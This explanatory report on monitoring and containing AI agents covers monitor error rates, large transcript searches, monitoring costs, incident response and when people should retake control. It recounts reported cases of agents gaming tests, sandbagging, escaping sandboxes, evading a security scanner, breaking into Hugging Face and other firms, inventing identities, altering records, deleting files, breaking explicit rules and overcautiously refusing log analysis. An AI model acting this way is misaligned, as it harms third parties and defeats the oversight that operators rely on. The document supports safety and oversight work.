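Hall and Thompson (2026) measured this trade-off in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, using transcripts that human reviewers had labelled. The transcripts came from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and included reward hacking, where an agent cheats to get a good score on its task, and sandbagging, where it hides how capable it is. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the best of the AI auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. In most of the sandbagging cases, researchers had told a model to sabotage its task and then edited those instructions out of its reasoning, so auditors might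 do better or worse on sandbagging that nobody requested.

If ten of 10,000 transcripts contained sandbagging, an auditor that caught eight of them with a 5% false-alarm rate would also wrongly flag about 500 others. Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested don't look practical where catching nearly every case is very important, but they think the models are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is on average.

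The second use works only when misbehaviour is fairly common. An investigator who knows a monitor's error rates can estimate the true share of bad transcripts with this formula:

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

If an auditor with an 80% catch rate and a 5% false-alarm rate flags 8% of transcripts, the true share of bad transcripts is (8% − 5%) ÷ (80% − 5%), or 4%. If the false-alarm rate is really 4%, the answer becomes 5.3%, which is still a useful estimate. But if only one transcript in 100,000 is bad, the auditor flags 5.00075% of transcripts, compared with 5% if none are bad, and nobody knows a monitor's false-alarm rate precisely enough to detect that difference.

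These calculations also assume that the human reviewer never makes a mistake. Srikumar and Nguyen point to computer security teams, where analysts receive thousands of alerts a day and routinely miss important signals, and 71% report burnout. Reviewing agents may be even harder, because reviewers need to know the field the agent works in. In lending, for instance, they have to tell whether an agent's judgement about a client was defensible or discriminatory.

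Anthropic found a related problem in its own training. Automated monitors flagged flaws in some training environments, the simulated tasks a model practises on. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed these flags as false alarms, so the flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is tightening its rules for dismissing a flag. If reviewers at the company with two monitors wrongly dismissed one real alert in five, the company would deal with between six and seven harmful calls a day instead of about eight.

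### When two monitors make the same mistake

A second monitor removes 99% of the first one's false alarms only if the two make unrelated errors. Suppose half of the first monitor's 10,000 false alarms come from a nightly clean-up job that looks like mass deletion, and the second monitor also wrongly flags this job. The second monitor then passes on all 5,000 of those false alarms and about 50 of the rest, so reviewers get around 5,050 instead of 100. Shared errors also make a second monitor less useful when either one can raise an alert. If both miss the same harmful calls, using both catches no more of those calls than using one.

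Two monitors are likely to make the same errors because they may be copies of the same model, or different models trained on similar text. They also often read the same transcript, which includes the agent's own explanation of what it is doing.

When METR investigated a break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it used AI agents to analyse the transcripts. According to Hall and Thompson, METR found that one of the reviewing models, GPT-5.6 Sol, often uncritically adopted the view of the agent it was reviewing. METR also warned that its methods might not have detected deception by the reviewing agents. Hall and Thompson have begun to study whether a model can faithfully audit another model from the same company.

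Anthropic found the same weakness when it ran several monitors on three of its own incidents. A newer set of monitors, which read the agent's reasoning after the session, caught two incidents but missed the one that worried Anthropic most. In that incident, Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this and concluded that no real harm was happening. Anthropic's new blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. The security classifiers that ship with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents, and the auto-mode classifier would have blocked two.

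Anthropic also gave fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual tool call results from that incident, without the preceding context. The copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than the original agent was. This suggests that what a monitor reads can matter as much as which model is used. An operator could have one monitor read the whole transcript, to catch harm that builds up over many steps, and another read only the tool calls and their results, so that the agent's explanations can't influence it. Their errors would probably overlap less than those of two monitors reading the same text, although Anthropic's experiment did not test such a pair.

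Reasoning is still worth reading, since it may show a plan before the agent acts on it. But Anthropic cautions that models don't always write down everything they think. Rewarding or penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning can make this worse, because the model may learn to hide its real reasons. Anthropic therefore tries to keep reasoning out of training. In spring 2026 it discovered that several configuration errors had let reasoning into a fraction of its training runs. Anthropic later modified its blocking classifier before using it in training, to avoid giving models an incentive to evade it.

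The catch rate is the hardest of these numbers to measure. Reviewers can count false alarms by checking alerts, but missed cases produce no alerts. Tarre reports that OpenAI could not yet confidently measure how many cases its March system missed in real traffic. Developers therefore write artificial transcripts that contain harmful actions and count how many the monitor flags. The result depends on how closely the artificial cases resemble real ones. Even if one stage scores well, later stages can lose cases it caught. If the first monitor catches 90% of cases, the second passes 80% of those to human reviewers, and the reviewers act on 90% of what they receive, the whole system deals with about 65% of cases.

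### Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts

The largest published search of agent transcripts began with a much smaller one that missed an incident. In July 2026, Anthropic looked for cases in which Claude had reached real computer systems during security tests that should have had no internet connection. It scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have got online, and found three incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, its staff came across another set of runs with internet access, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

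Anthropic says that it relied on an AI agent's search, partly because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, and that the search missed the extra set of runs. A more accurate monitor would not have found the fourth incident by reading the original 141,000 transcripts, because the incident was not among them.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included all the transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as training environments, logs of subagents (agents that other agents start), and many evaluations unrelated to security. Anthropic doesn't list customer traffic among them, so we can't assume the search checked how Claude behaves for customers.

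The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses (the numbers that identify computers on the internet). It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9% of the total, and Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe or worse, though it may have found milder ones.

The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in every 69 million transcripts. When incidents are this rare, even an excellent second stage creates a lot of work. If Claude had wrongly flagged 0.1% of the transcripts it reviewed, people would have had 9,200 false alarms to check. Each of the seven runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work by the agent, so properly checking a transcript like that takes far longer than five minutes.

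Finding all four known incidents again is a useful but small test, because a search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew what the four looked like before it ran the search. The first stage suited Anthropic's question, which was whether other runs had reached the internet, but it could have missed an agent that deleted files on an internal computer if no web or IP address appeared in the transcript. The search is good evidence that few incidents of this type occurred in the traffic it covered, but much weaker evidence about other kinds of harm.

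### Traffic that no monitor sees

Sometimes a monitor isn't running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report. From May 2025, Anthropic released models with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons, but until April 2026 those classifiers did not work on the platforms where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, often without screening that could stop even less capable attackers.

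The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so reviewers received nothing. But because the raw transcripts survived, Anthropic could check them once it discovered the gap.

Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people sent during the period, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which testers tried to get harmful answers. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen exercise transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations covered knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That conclusion depends heavily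 on Sonnet 5, because staff had no reason to read a transcript that it didn't flag.

These were mostly conversations, not agents at work, but the same thing could happen to an agent's monitor. A monitor produces no alerts if someone has switched it off, or if it is working and finds no problems. An operator can tell the difference by regularly sending a harmless test call that should trigger an alert through every route its agents use. It can also compare the number of tool calls its systems carried out with the number its monitor read. Anthropic might have missed the gap even with these checks, because its first Risk Report, in February, had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. The company now thinks it more likely that similar problems exist elsewhere without its knowledge.

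Coverage figures can also mislead, because they depend on which traffic a company counts. In March, OpenAI said that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. In October, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reported that a three-week test by staff from METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. METR estimated that 99.2% of internal Codex traffic was eligible for monitoring, but only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from agents that reached OpenAI's stronger models through another internal route (Cross, 2026, *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring*). OpenAI says it has since fixed all the weaknesses that affected safeguards in use, but the testers have not verified this.

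Some companies deliberately check only a sample of their traffic. Network engineers do this when they log one packet in every thousand, and Srikumar and Nguyen recommend learning from their example. Sampling works well for measuring common problems but can miss rare ones. If ten calls in a million are harmful, a company that handles a million calls a day and reads one in a thousand will find a harmful call about once every 100 days. Anthropic's sampled reviews of its security tests had the same limitation.

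### What checking costs

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that a bank using agents to sign up clients would find it impractical to keep and process a log of everything the agents do. Storage alone would probably be affordable. If each tool call and its result take up 20 kilobytes, a million calls a day add up to about seven terabytes a year. Storing that much would cost under $200 a month at a typical cloud price of two cents per gigabyte. Most of the expense comes from reading the log, protecting the client data in it, and collecting records from the other companies involved.

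The computation a monitor needs depends on how often it reads and how much it reads each time. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps of equal length. A monitor that reads the transcript once, at the end, reads 200 steps. One that rereads the whole transcript after every step reads 1 + 2 + … + 200, or 20,100 steps, about 100 times as much. If it rereads only after every 20th step, it reads 1,100. The agent also processes its earlier steps each time it chooses a new one, so a monitor of similar size that rereads after every step can need about as much computation as the agent. The Partnership on AI likewise warns that monitoring can add costs comparable to those of running agents, which are already expensive. Reusing earlier calculations reduces the computation for both the agent and the monitor.

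The figures are much lower for a different kind of check. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the extra computing needed for its constitutional classifiers, which detect rule-breaking in a model's output, from 23% of the computing used to run the model to about 1%. It now runs a light check on everything and a heavier analysis only on the small share that the light check flags. The reduction is plausible. If the heavier analysis still adds 23% to the computing for the traffic it examines, and the light check flags 2% of traffic, the analysis adds about 0.5% overall, which leaves another 0.5% for the light check. The total could not stay at 1% if the light check flagged more than about 4% of traffic. For comparison, the first stage of Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts flagged 1.9%.

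The 1% figure is therefore believable for what it measures, but it is a poor basis for budgeting for agents. The classifiers screen for prohibited content, which is often recognisable from a single exchange. To decide whether 400 refunds were authorised, a monitor may need the whole session and some knowledge of the shop's rules. The figure also covers only computing, not the people who check the alerts.

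A detailed investigation costs much more. METR's team had about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face break-in, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). It also had 1.2 million file fragments from a message board the agents had set up. Hall and Thompson report that the team spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse this material, about $300 per transcript, and OpenAI had to raise the team's usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. At $300 each, reviewing the 9.2 million transcripts in the second stage of Anthropic's search would have cost almost $3 billion. Developers can afford to read a few transcripts in depth or a huge number superficially, so they use the cheap filter to select which ones to read closely.

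Srikumar and Nguyen advise operators to monitor high-stakes uses most heavily, instead of choosing what to check based on engineering budgets. In their example, an agent that checks loan applications for compliance needs more monitoring than one that summarises meetings. The shop could review every refund but only a sample of its agent's code edits. But the level of monitoring has to depend on what each agent can access as well as its task, or an agent like the one at PocketOS would get little monitoring.

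## Stopping an agent and repairing the damage

When a monitor raises an alert, someone has to stop the agent, deal with whatever it has already started and repair what they can. A small shop and a large AI developer follow much the same steps, but they can stop different things.

### After the alert

Suppose the online shop's agent pays its 400 refunds at a rate of one every two seconds, and a monitor flags the burst at the 30th refund, a minute after it started. The shop first pauses the agent, so the harness stops carrying out its tool calls. Pausing is usually better than deleting the session, because the agent can resume if the alarm is false.

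The shop then revokes the agent's credentials. This matters even when the agent has stopped, because a script it started earlier can keep paying refunds. The cybersecurity news site CyberScoop reports that by 4 July 2026, agents at OpenAI had a permanent account on one of the company's servers and scripts that ran commands there. The shop therefore needs to cancel every key the agent could have read or created, as well as the ones the shop gave it. Cutting the machine's network access should stop most of what the shop has overlooked.

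Before repairing anything, the shop copies the transcript, the payment records and the affected files, because a repair can destroy evidence of what happened. It can then restore the old code and ask the payment company to cancel any refunds that haven't gone through. It tells the customers who received money or emails by mistake. Finally, it changes the rules, for example by requiring a person's approval after every ten refunds.

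### An incomplete repair at OpenAI

OpenAI took many of these steps in early July 2026 and had to start again two weeks later. In many of its training runs and security tests, it had not given agents internet access or a way to contact each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents gained both through Artifactory, the server that supplied their software packages. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May. CyberScoop reports that a monitoring tool flagged activity on 27 June, but OpenAI let the run continue.

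On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the server. OpenAI took it offline, revoked credentials, blocked a known route to administrator rights and rebuilt the server. Rebuilding it also wiped the message board the agents had been using. According to CyberScoop, the tests resumed on 7 July. By 8 July the agents had found another way onto the internet and built a new message board by writing messages in folder names. Three days later they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

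The leaders of the July response did not know about the message board, although colleagues had seen signs of it in May. They closed particular holes and then put agents back on the same difficult tests with the same kind of server. Closing one hole does little to stop an agent persistent enough to look for another, so the responders needed to know what the agents were trying to do before restarting the tests.

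OpenAI discovered the wider problem on 19 July, when a security alert flagged unusual use of credentials. The next day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, and it disclosed its involvement on 21 July. The technology site Tom's Hardware counts ten days between the attack and OpenAI telling Hugging Face. For most of that time OpenAI didn't know what its agents had done, so better detection would have shortened the delay more than faster notification.

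### Why time to containment matters

Dehghantanha proposes time to containment as one measure of an agent system's security. Containment time includes the time needed to notice a problem, decide what to do and carry out the decision. At one refund every two seconds, the shop's agent pays 30 refunds in a minute and 150 in five minutes. After 14 minutes it has paid all 400, and pausing it can no longer prevent any of them.

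Deletions can be much faster, as PocketOS found. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) describes an unverified report that a Claude Code agent deleted about 48,000 files in 103 seconds in September 2026, or roughly 470 files a second. Stopping the agent after one minute would have saved about 20,000 files, but after two minutes all of them would have been gone.

OpenAI's new procedure, described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), allows much more time than this. It aims for an alert within 30 minutes after monitoring surfaces a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An hour is far too long to stop a mass deletion, but the Hugging Face break-in developed over several days. OpenAI estimates that its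 current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. This estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring.

Pausing an agent when in doubt can make sense even if most alerts are false. Suppose 7.5% of alerts are real, as with the two monitors in the earlier example, and each pause costs $200 in lost work. Pausing is worthwhile on average if it prevents more than about $2,700 of damage per real alert. When actions take only seconds, a program has to pause the agent. OpenAI says it eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

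### What operators and developers can stop

An operator can stop its own agent without waiting for the developer, because the operator controls the harness, the credentials it issued and often the machine. It can also restore its own files, but it can't change the underlying model or prevent the same fault from causing damage at another company.

The developer can block a customer's account, which cuts off every agent using the model through it. It can also change a safeguard for all customers at once or withdraw the model. These actions can affect more agents than an operator's can, but they don't stop scripts already running on a customer's machines or restore deleted files. Withdrawing a model also interrupts agents that were working properly.

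Safeguards can get in the way of a repair. When Hugging Face tried to use two of Anthropic's models to analyse the logs of the break-in, both refused because the logs contained real attack commands, Tom's Hardware reports. Hugging Face instead used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which means anyone can download and run it. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the company used it to reconstruct a timeline of about 17,600 events. Hugging Face also closed the two weaknesses that had let the agents run code, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced credentials.

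Once a model's weights are public, the developer can't withdraw the copies people run themselves, add safeguards to them or block their users. It can only stop offering the download, and others may keep sharing it. An operator can shut down its own copy but not anyone else's. If a criminal is running an agent, the victim can only keep it out of the victim's own systems, and only whoever controls the computers it runs on can stop it. Members of the US Congress introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" in July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu, but a switch held by a developer could not stop copies that people already run themselves.

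The same independence let Hugging Face investigate without a developer's permission and keep the stolen credentials in its logs on its own systems.

### Two deletions and what survived them

In November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages in an old set of lecture notes. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reports that Claude deleted a year of constitutional law notes and Baude's current syllabus. Baude recovered everything from Dropbox, which keeps earlier versions of files. Cross points out that Claude could not reach those versions.

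Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* relays an October 2026 report from the newspaper Aftonbladet, whose sources said that an agent with access to the production server had deleted a finished season of the Swedish television show *The Challenge*. The backup had failed, so the producers had to re-edit the whole season from the raw footage.

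TV4, the broadcaster that commissioned the show, investigated and blamed "the human factor", not AI. Both accounts could be true, since a person may have given an agent too much access or neglected the backup. But the disagreement makes this case weak evidence about how agents behave. It is better evidence that backups matter, because a working one would have made the loss much smaller, whether a person or an agent deleted the edit.

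A second copy must therefore be recent and impossible for the agent to delete, and someone must have checked that it can be restored. At PocketOS, the agent was able to delete the live backups, and the older copy was not recent. In the September case that Cross describes, the agent reportedly also wiped the local Git history, which would normally have let the developer return to earlier versions.

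When no copy survives, recovery depends on whether people still have the material they worked from. The television producers had their footage, and Crane had payment records and emails, so both could rebuild much of what they had lost, though only with a lot of work. An operator can estimate this work in advance by asking how long it would take to recreate each set of files an agent can delete.

Backups don't help once information has left the operator's systems. In one OpenAI test, a model was supposed to post its results only to the company's Slack, but it escaped its sandbox and published them on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants in a public contest had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it. That disclosure did little obvious harm, but if the model had published customers' details, OpenAI could not have made them private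 again.

### When should a person take back control?

Many mistakes are smaller than deleting a database, and it is less clear whether the supervisor should take over or let the agent continue. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) studies this decision on the assumption that one mistake makes others more likely. For example, a coding agent might misread a failed test and edit the wrong file, and the confusing result could lead it into another error.

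They use a Hawkes process, a mathematical model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. In its simplest form, some incidents happen on their own at a base rate, and each incident directly triggers *n* others on average. Those trigger more in turn, so each original incident leads to 1 + *n* + *n*² + … incidents in total, including itself. If *n* is below one, this sum equals 1 ÷ (1 − *n*), which gives:

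long-run rate = base rate ÷ (1 − *n*)

If the shop's agents have a base rate of two incidents a month and *n* is 0.5, the shop will see four a month. If *n* is 0.9, it will see 20, and reducing *n* to 0.8 would halve the rate. But if *n* is 0.1, breaking every chain would prevent just 10% of incidents. When *n* is one or more, the rate never stabilizes.

Yan and colleagues' version has two kinds of incident. In a state incident, the agent gets a fact about its project or surroundings wrong, and in an action incident, it attempts something it can't or mustn't do. Each kind can trigger both kinds, and the effect of an incident fades with time. Checking reduces the effect of past incidents but leaves the base rate unchanged:

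current rate = base rate + (1 − checking effort) × remaining effect of past incidents

Checking effort ranges from zero to one. With the values chosen for the simulation, each incident eventually triggers about 0.5 others if nobody checks the agent's work.

At any moment the project is either in autonomous mode, with almost no checking, or under human control, where a person works with AI assistance and chooses how much to check. Human control costs more. Let *V* be the expected value of the rest of the project in a given mode, after subtracting costs and a penalty for risk. The best rate of switching to the other mode is:

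switching rate = (*V* in the other mode − *V* in the current mode − 0.20) ÷ 0.30

The 0.20 is the penalty for a handover, and the 0.30 comes from a separate penalty on rapid switching. The rate must be between zero and four. If human control is worth 0.50 more than autonomy, the rate is one, so the average wait is one unit of time in a project of eight units. If the advantage is less than 0.20, the agent should keep working.

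A real supervisor doesn't know these values. Yan and colleagues therefore trained a program to make the decision by trial and error, using the project's quality and a record of past incidents that gives recent ones more weight. The table shows how the program behaved in simulated projects that began in autonomous mode. A burst is at least three incidents within one unit of time.

| Simulation | Time under human control | Incidents per project | Projects with a burst |
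|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 46.4% | 5.40 | 45.9% |
| Triggering effect halved | 0.9% | 5.59 | 45.9% |
| Triggering effect 50% stronger | 73.6% | 5.13 | 38.6% |
| Fixed cost of human control 25% lower | 76.0% | 5.05 | 36.7% |
| Fixed cost of human control 25% higher | 13.7% | 6.20 | 57.4% |

The stronger triggering effect led to fewer incidents because the program kept a person in control for longer. The total fell only slightly, though, because the base rate alone produces an average of 4.8 incidents per project, which checking cannot prevent in this model. The cost of people's time affected the number of incidents more than the strength of the triggering effect did. When Yan and colleagues doubled the handover fee, projects that began under human control stayed there for 82.5% of the time, up from 58.4%.

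On a combined score for quality, cost and risk, the program beat leaving the agent alone by 4.5 points and keeping a person in control throughout by 1.4 points. Without the weighted incident history, the program scored worse than keeping a person in control. But the same history did not improve two other learning methods, and the reported margins of error don't account for chance variation in training. The simulation is therefore stronger evidence for this particular program than for a general rule that supervisors should track incident history.

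Yan and colleagues also tested whether real incidents cluster. They fitted their model to records of coding agents and tested it on 78 other sessions, which contained 52 errors. Including past errors improved the model's predictions about as much as raising the probability it gave each actual error by 21%. They found a smaller improvement in a second set of 950 agent runs. They describe this work as exploratory, and their labels for the coding errors are provisional.

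Better prediction doesn't prove that one error causes another. A difficult task can cause both early and late errors, in which case there would be no chain of errors to interrupt by taking over after the first. Yan and colleagues cite more direct evidence from an experiment in which planting errors in a model's earlier steps made its later steps less accurate. But the effect disappeared in the versions that reasoned before answering, so it may be weak in many current agents.

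The decision rule also assumes that the supervisor sees every incident immediately, but at OpenAI, weeks passed between the first signs of trouble and a full response. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that such delays let incidents build up and may make continuous supervision more valuable. They also assume that checking works and doesn't affect how severe each incident is. Even at the highest switching rate in their model, handing over control takes a quarter of a time unit on average, and they say critical incidents may need an immediate override instead. Their rule is better suited to planning supervision over a long project than to stopping a sudden deletion.

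### Pauses and restarts in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal use of the model that published its results on GitHub. The model had spent an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox, where earlier models had given up. In another task it split a password-like token in two to get past a security scanner.

OpenAI restored limited access after adding the whole-session monitor and rerunning some of the failed tasks. It had also built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and given users a better view of what the model was doing. OpenAI reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks after access resumed.

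An OpenAI employee who posts as roon took it as a good sign for safety that a "well loved system was taken down for further testing" even though the company's own work suffered. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, also praised the pause but objected to the restart. He argued that OpenAI had become better at catching the model's attempts to get around restrictions but hadn't removed its tendency to make them. OpenAI did try to address this by retraining the model, but the rerun results it published describe how many unwanted actions the safeguards caught and don't show whether the model attempted fewer.

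OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in was broader. It quarantined the weights of the internal model mainly responsible and stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI fairly soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each piece of work separately before letting it resume. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold while it used smaller runs to test the models' behaviour and the new safeguards. The company has also set clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, because it had no clear rules when the agents' activity was first discovered.

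After its own incidents that summer, Anthropic paused cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models by outside testers, and briefly paused its internal tests. It restarted the internal tests after it had installed the blocking monitor described earlier, searched recent transcripts for sandbox escapes, and moved high-risk tests to stronger sandboxes. Outside testers had to agree to keep tests offline by default, check the sandbox before every test, and state exactly which systems the model may touch. Anthropic also wants them to confirm that each task has a solution, because agents often look for ways around a task they can't complete.

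Anthropic also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments remained paused pending human review or an updated monitor.

A developer can sometimes undo training by restoring a saved version of the model, the same way Baude recovered the lecture notes. In February, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was addressing notes to a "reviewer" nobody had mentioned and adding disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training by returning to a version saved before the model learned these habits, and changed the training environments that had encouraged them.

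In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems and required every repaired one to pass a new review before use. Some flawed environments still got through, and the company suspects that they contributed to the incidents it later disclosed.

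## What has gone wrong with agents so far

Most of the incidents behind those pauses happened in security tests, where the tester had told the model to break into something and switched off some of the safeguards that customers' agents normally have. Customers' agents usually do ordinary work with released models. Developers also give agents ordinary work internally, but often with unreleased models. Only incidents in customer use are direct evidence of how risky agents are after release, and these are the most poorly recorded.

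### Customer use

Several of the customer incidents that reached the press in 2026 involved deleted files. PocketOS lost its live database and Baude lost a year of lecture notes, but both got their data back. The evidence is weaker for the other two losses, 48,000 files and a Swedish television season.

These cases probably aren't typical. People notice when their files are gone, but an agent that emails a customer list to the wrong supplier may leave no obvious sign. Crane also chose to publish what happened at PocketOS, and many companies would not have done so.

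Sometimes an outsider can't tell whether there was an incident. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) relays a research group's report that many agents on a Chinese cloud platform queried a mapping service and varied their requests to get past its anti-bot systems. Apparently no human told them to do this. But without seeing the operator's instructions, outsiders can't easily tell whether the agents exceeded their authority or did what somebody wanted.

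### OpenAI's test and the Hugging Face break-in

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI wanted to measure the limit of its models' abilities, so it ran the test without the classifiers that block such attacks in its public products.

The agents went to Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. OpenAI reports that they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Some agents also copied private test data into a public dataset. The agents used passwords and keys exposed on the internet to enter four accounts at four other services, according to OpenAI's (2026) updates to its first disclosure. They also gained administrator access to one of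 OpenAI's own research clusters, but OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

The set-up had other faults besides the insecure software server described earlier. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task. Agents spend longer on hard tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Still, OpenAI concluded that tasks with no acceptable way to give up were a major cause.

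Most of the agents had already got the correct answer by cheating. They had read online that the test also checked how an agent found its answer, so they kept attacking Hugging Face to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the extra days of attacks did not raise their scores.

The badly built test was only part of the problem. One agent wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but gave its goal as a reason to continue. OpenAI also found that one of the training runs that contributed to the main model had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating, such as searching for hidden files and probing network settings. OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to cheat in the same way on the security test.

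### Anthropic's four test incidents

Anthropic's four incidents also happened in security tests without the usual safeguards. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it with access. The instructions also did not limit where Claude could look for the hidden answer. The same outside company had built all four tests.

Of the first three incidents Anthropic disclosed, the most serious in impact was Claude Opus 4.7's attack on a real company that happened to share a name with the fictional target. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the model got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added that the model had also deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and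 ran on 15 real systems, and it used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application but stopped when it concluded that the company was real. In the fourth case, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to find a way to abort its task.

In July, Anthropic thought these were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. By September it had changed its mind, and it now describes two faults in the models: they interpreted evidence selectively to justify continuing, and they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

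The revised explanation is based on better evidence than the first. Anthropic restarted the models from points partway through the incidents and changed what they saw. When there were clearer signs that the system was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged more possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model's decision to stop had seemed encouraging in July, but the model continued attacking in most of the reruns.

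Anthropic also simulated the kind of task in which these incidents occurred. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly this time, that the system was simulated. They may behave better on real systems, but the experiment can't confirm that.

### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Google

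In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, Liu and Gold report in *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident*. The institute had deliberately switched on internet access and lowered safeguards for the tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the ten were among 43 runs of Mythos 5. If those 43 runs are part of the 122, Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in 21% of its runs and the other models did so in about 1% of theirs.

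In the most serious run, an agent invented several identities to persuade reviewers to accept malicious code into a public software project. It also sent people messages and files directly. When somebody challenged it, it altered earlier records and considered starting again under a new name. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

Anthropic called the conditions deliberately permissive because the testers had set no specific restrictions on how the models could use the internet. That criticism is fair, but even without a specific rule against inventing people, an agent could infer that the reviewers hadn't agreed to take part. The institute no longer enables internet access by default in its security tests.

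In a milder incident in May, Google's Gemini model guessed login details for the websites of three real companies during a test, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Google says the model stopped each time.

### Ordinary tasks inside the developers

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed incidents that mostly began with much more ordinary work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) places them in the company's own tests and internal work. News reports often attribute them to "Anthropic's agents", which could suggest that customers were running the agents.

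The false murder tip came from an automated test in which Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and submitted a made-up witness account of someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page didn't describe a suspect. It left the name and contact fields blank.

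Bot Mutiny reports that Claude's instructions for this test prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not mention forms. Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample content and not trying to mislead anyone. That is plausible, and if so, the problem was mainly that nobody foresaw what a harmless-sounding task could involve. A rule against submitting any form would have prevented the incident.

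The tip did little practical damage. The police found it marked as spam in the website's records, and nobody had forwarded it to them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). But Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and more than another week to tell the police. The department called the delay unacceptable. In that time, a convincing tip could have sent detectives after the wrong person.

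In a separate case, Claude submitted forms to a government website, though Cross reports that its instructions explicitly prohibited submitting them. This is a clearer fault in the model than the murder tip, because Claude had a relevant rule and broke it.

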